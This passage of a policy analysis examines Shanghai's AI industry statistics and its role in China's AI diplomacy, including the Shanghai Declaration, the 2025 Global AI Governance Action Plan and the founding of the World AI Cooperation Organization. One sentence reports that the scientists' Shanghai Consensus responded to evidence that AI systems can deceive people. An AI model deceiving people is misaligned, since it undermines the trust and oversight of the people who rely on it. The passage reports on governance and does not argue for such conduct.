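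| 2018 | 134 | Wenhui Daily |
| 2020 (probable year) | over 220 | Xinmin |
| 2021 | 305.7 | Wang |
| 2022 | 382.1 | Wenhui Daily |

Output in 2022 was within 5% of the 400 billion yuan planned for 2025. The target was easy to reach. The planned growth of 12% a year is consistent with a starting point of about 220 billion yuan in 2020, but the industry had grown far beyond that by the time the commission published the plan in the last days of 2021. Reaching the target from the 2021 level required growth of only about 7% a year.

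The city later estimated output of more than 550 billion yuan for 2025, up over 30% in a year, which would be well above the target. That implies output of roughly 420 billion yuan in 2024 and growth of only about 5% a year from 2022 to 2024, when large models were the industry's main excitement. Either growth almost stopped and then rose sharply, or the city changed what it was counting. The second explanation is plausible, because Article 38 of the regulation required the statistics department to draw up new categories for the AI industry. Estimates of the workforce also vary, from 230,000 for 2021 to 180,000 at the 2022 conference and 250,000 in Jin and Qian's article.

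None of this isolates the mayor's own effect. Output grew by about 28% a year from 2018 to 2020, before Gong's government had much time to influence it, and by about 32% a year over the next two years, a small difference given how rough the figures are. A fair test of the city's policy would compare Shanghai with Beijing, Shenzhen and Hangzhou over the same years, but it still would not separate Gong's work from that of the Party secretary, the departments and the districts. Xuhui District, for instance, has a quarter of the city's key AI companies, and China Daily reports that the district's technology industry began with microelectronics four decades ago.

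## Shanghai's part in China's AI diplomacy

The national government gave the conference its diplomatic role. In 2023 Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for governments. The UN General Assembly later unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build up their own AI. In 2024 the national government added a governance meeting to Shanghai's yearly AI conference instead of starting a new event, probably because the conference already had foreign guests and the staff to run it.

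The city and the Foreign Ministry prepared the meeting together. On 20 June 2024, Vice-mayor Chen Jie and Sun Xiaobo of the ministry briefed reporters on the preparations, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality. Sun returned for the city's briefings in 2025 and 2026.

Two weeks later Premier Li Qiang opened the conference with three suggestions, according to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He said countries should do research together and let data and equipment cross borders freely. They should help developing countries and offer small businesses cheap AI services. And they should coordinate their rules and technical standards through an international mechanism open to everyone, so that AI stays "safe, reliable, and controllable".

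The foreign guests the ministry named were the head of Brazil's supreme court, the president of the New Development Bank and the head of UNIDO. None of them was leading a country at the time. Two years later, a president and two prime ministers spoke at the opening, so the conference had quickly gained diplomatic standing.

### The Shanghai Declaration

It is unclear whose document the Shanghai Declaration is. The Foreign Ministry wrote that "the conference" issued it, while Jin and Qian credited the city. The English text, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), uses "we" throughout without defining it.

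The Declaration is a political statement and is not binding. It lists no state as a signatory and has no ratification clause, no deadlines and no body to check compliance. Its last paragraph looks forward to "positive responses" from governments, scientists and companies, which suggests that governments had not already signed it.

Gong has no recorded part in it. The ministry's report names Chen Jining and Wu Zhenglong as attending the opening, but not the mayor.

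The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance has an introduction, which calls for AI development and safety together, and five parts. The first part, on development, covers research, data, industry and training. It also calls for countries to "avoid technical barriers" and to have "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" in developing and using AI. Each country should be free to write its own AI laws, and foreign suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to. The declaration names no government, but the line about barriers fits China's complaints about US chip restrictions.

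The second part, on safety, called for AI systems that people can review, monitor and trace, based on human decision-making and supervision. It encouraged countries to set up testing "based on AI risk levels" and ethical review "in light of their national conditions", so each government could decide how strict to be. It asked industry to write "more timely and agile self-discipline norms", which resembles the agile governance in Shanghai's own AI law. Most of the remaining commitments concern stolen personal data, hacking, disinformation, and the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime.

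The third part, on international governance, supports the United Nations as "the main channel", calls for a stronger voice for developing countries, and includes an agreement to share methods for testing, certifying and regulating AI. It uses "controllability" again, as in the introduction, without defining it. The fourth part promises public consultation and education about AI, and the fifth lists beneficial uses, such as environmental protection, health care and care for the elderly.

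Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institute for International Studies, told Jin and Qian that the Declaration puts the development of the AI industry before security, which is rare among AI initiatives. The order of the text supports Lu's reading, since development comes first and gets seven paragraphs, against five for safety. But the Declaration contains no statement that development should take priority when the two conflict. The split is also nearly even if related parts are included, with eight paragraphs on safety and governance and nine on development and beneficial uses.

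The drafters set no limits on development itself, which is a better sign of their priorities. They did not describe any kind of AI that companies should not build, or any test result that should stop a release.

At a press briefing in July 2025, the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality listed carrying out the Declaration as part of the city's work on AI governance, along with revising the 2022 AI regulation and setting up an ethics committee. The office did not explain which measures carried out which promises, so it is difficult to tell whether the Declaration changed anything.

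### The premier's proposal and the Action Plan of 2025

Li Qiang returned on 26 July 2025 with a more ambitious proposal, a World AI Cooperation Organization with Shanghai as its tentative seat. The other suggestions were close to those of 2024. Li said that people must remain in control of AI however it develops, and that it should be a public good for the whole world. The newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) published English versions of the official report and of the plan released that day.

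The Global AI Governance Action Plan has 13 points. It starts with the opportunities of AI, then covers innovation, industry, infrastructure, open-source software, data and energy. Safety is the tenth point, so Lu's remark about the Declaration would apply to the plan too.

The safety point is nevertheless more specific than the Declaration. The drafters asked for:

- timely risk assessments, with different rules for different levels of risk
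- shared information about threats, and arrangements for emergencies
- research into making AI systems easier to interpret
- ways to trace AI services back to their source, to prevent misuse

In the eleventh point they supported two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. The General Assembly created both a month later, Xinhua reported. The panel's 40 experts are to report to meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, praised both bodies, and Iraq, speaking for the developing countries' group and China, stressed that developing countries must take a full part. China was thus backing a UN process that the EU also supported, while proposing an organisation of its own.

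The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists several smaller projects also launched at the opening, including a research centre on AI governance, an initiative on open-source AI, a disaster-warning system called MAZU, and a collection of Chinese AI projects in other countries.

On 25 July, a group of scientists released the "Shanghai Consensus", a document separate from the Declaration, after meetings that two Shanghai research institutes had helped to organise. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, was closely involved. In response to evidence that AI systems can deceive people, the scientists wanted developers to test models internally and through outsiders before deployment, and to warn governments when a model becomes capable of something dangerous, such as helping non-experts make biochemical weapons. They also wanted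 countries to agree on red lines and ways to verify compliance. The Action Plan, released the next day, contains no red lines.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization took about a year. Xi took the idea to the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in November 2025. On 17 June 2026 the central government said it was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The World AI Conference in Shanghai was by then a national project. Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the state planning agency, announced in Beijing the same day that China would host it in July, according to Xinhua's *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026).

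Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had announced its membership before that day. It lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela as signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

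Xi opened the conference the next morning and announced the new organisation. His speech made four points, according to a translated report carried by the brokerage Webull. The first was open innovation, including open-source AI. The second was safety. He said governments should build up laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses, prevent misuse, and keep AI always under human control. He also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above everyone else's. The third point was respect between civilisations, and the fourth was global governance, with an important role for the United Nations and help for poorer countries.

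Xi gave safety a more prominent place than it has in the Action Plan, but the complaint about national security comes under the same heading. A government could therefore agree with Xi about human control and still suspect that part of the safety message was aimed at export restrictions.

State television listed the organisation's three main tasks in a report that the technology site IT Home republished on 19 July. The priority is to help countries build their own AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The organisation will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage them to build open-source systems together. Finally, it will support the UN Charter and help carry out the UN's development goals and its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

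None of the three tasks involves inspecting AI companies or approving models. State television described the organisation as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and said that membership would not put "unnecessary" (不必要的) constraints on a country's AI development. This wording allows for necessary constraints, but the report gives no example of one. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) says the founding agreement's stated aims include AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. It is unclear how the organisation would pursue safety.

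Eight more countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization agreement at the end of July: Dominica on the 30th, then Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on the 31st, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. China had been the first to ratify the agreement, three days earlier. The organisation had a seat but was not yet fully operating, and Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would keep working to get it running and invited more countries to join.

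The membership is broad but leaves out much of the AI industry. Stan and Fudan University name neither the United States nor any member of the European Union among the signatories. Many governments sent officials to the conference but did not join.

### Wider access or Chinese influence

Supporters see the organisation as a way to give poorer countries a say. A commentary in Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, argued in November 2026 that AI governance was fragmented and lagged behind the technology, and that developing countries were badly under-represented in it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the 2026 opening that "every nation needs a seat at the table", and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, thought it could become a leading international institution.

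Guterres and Tokayev were guests at the ceremony, and Kazakhstan had just signed, so they were unlikely to criticize. The underlying argument is still good. Countries with few chips and AI engineers have little influence on rules written by countries that have many, and training and cheap access would help them whatever China's motives are.

A more suspicious reading is that China wants influence over the technology and standards other countries use. The organisation's second task, matching supply with demand, gives this some support. Under it, members are to pursue "AI+", the name of China's own national initiative. China is almost certainly the strongest supplier among the known members, so much of what they receive would probably be Chinese. A country that builds software for its hospitals or ministries on Chinese models has a practical reason to prefer technical standards that suit those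 models.

Chinese officials respond that members remain free to work with anyone else. The Action Plan proposes writing standards through established bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization, where China is one participant among many. Open-source models also give users more independence, since users can run and modify the software themselves.

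That answer is only partly convincing. A ministry that can modify a model may still depend on its supplier for chips, updates and trained staff. A product that enough countries use can also become the standard without a vote, so influence over standards does not require a new rule-making body.

The White House published its AI Action Plan two days before China published its own. Geopolitechs pointed out that the US stressed its own leadership in setting global standards, while China stressed the United Nations. The comparison is useful but a little generous to China, since a government can support the UN and also seek leadership for itself, for example by founding an organisation in Shanghai.

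Both readings could be true, since a country could gain cheap AI and also come to depend on China for it. Whether the benefit outweighs the dependence will turn on how members vote, who pays for the organisation and who staffs it. The agreement covers the organisation's structure and decision-making, but those rules won't be tested until it starts to spend money and choose projects.

People worried about dangerous AI have a different reason to be disappointed. The Shanghai Consensus called for an international body with the technical ability to help verify red lines, but the organisation's announced tasks are mostly about spreading AI. The organisation's defenders could reply that governments need to trust each other before they accept inspections, and that a cooperative body is a start. This is plausible, but a promise to avoid "unnecessary" constraints makes it harder to add strict rules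 later.

### The mayor's share of the work

Gong's role was mostly practical. On 14 July 2026, three days before Xi's speech, he chaired a city government meeting on final preparations and low-carbon agriculture, according to a machine-translated report carried by Webull. He asked officials to push ahead with the preparations, using the standard phrase about the Party committee's leadership.

The meeting's instructions were about organising the event. Departments were to rehearse the major events from beginning to end, improve services, attract product launches and use AI in and around the venue, so that the conference itself would demonstrate the technology. They were also to turn exhibits into products quickly and draw strong companies to the city. The report attributes most of this to the meeting and not to Gong personally. It acknowledges the conference's mission in China's foreign cooperation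 on AI, but mentions global governance only in the event's name.

Gong also received visitors, as did Chen Jining. The city's summaries for the weeks around the last two conferences, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Intl exchange activities of Shanghai leadership (July 21-27)* (2025) and Shanghai Municipal Government's *Intl exchange activities of Shanghai leadership (July 13-19)* (2026), show how they divided the work:

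| Date | Host | Visitor | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2025 | Gong | Majed Al Romaithi, Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | Investment in AI, green development, health care and services |
| 24 July 2025 | Chen | Geoffrey Hinton and other AI experts | AI governance and cooperation |
| 24 July 2025 | Gong | Richard Ravalomanana, president of Madagascar's Senate | Trade and industrial investment |
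| 16 July 2026 | Gong | Alexander De Croo, head of the UN Development Programme | Sustainable development; AI governance |
| 17 July 2026 | Gong | Anutin Charnvirakul, prime minister of Thailand | Technology, including AI; tourism |
| 18 July 2026 | Chen | Richard Sutton, AI researcher and Turing Award winner | Basic research and training |

Chen met the famous scientists in both years. He talked with Hinton about building a robust governance framework and steering AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". Two days earlier, Gong had encouraged the Abu Dhabi fund to expand in Shanghai and work with companies there. Rank alone does not explain who met whom, since Gong received a prime minister in 2026. Scheduling may explain some of the division, and six meetings are too few to establish a rule.

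Gong's meeting with De Croo, one of four, was mostly about a Shanghai centre for sustainable development that Gong wanted the city and the UN agency to open as soon as possible. He also said he expected the agency to support Shanghai's efforts to improve global AI governance. The summary doesn't specify those efforts or the support he had in mind. With Anutin, he kept to scientific cooperation, tourism and Shanghai's friendship ties with Bangkok and Chiang Mai.

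Shanghai also hosts international bodies. By July 2025 it had set up an AI cooperation centre for China and the other BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, and a centre linked to a global alliance on AI in manufacturing. The World AI Cooperation Organization will also need premises and local services, but Chen Jie, rather than Gong, explained in July 2026 how the city would use the headquarters. Gong left office before China ratified the agreement, and left the work of hosting the organisation to Zhu Zhongming's government.
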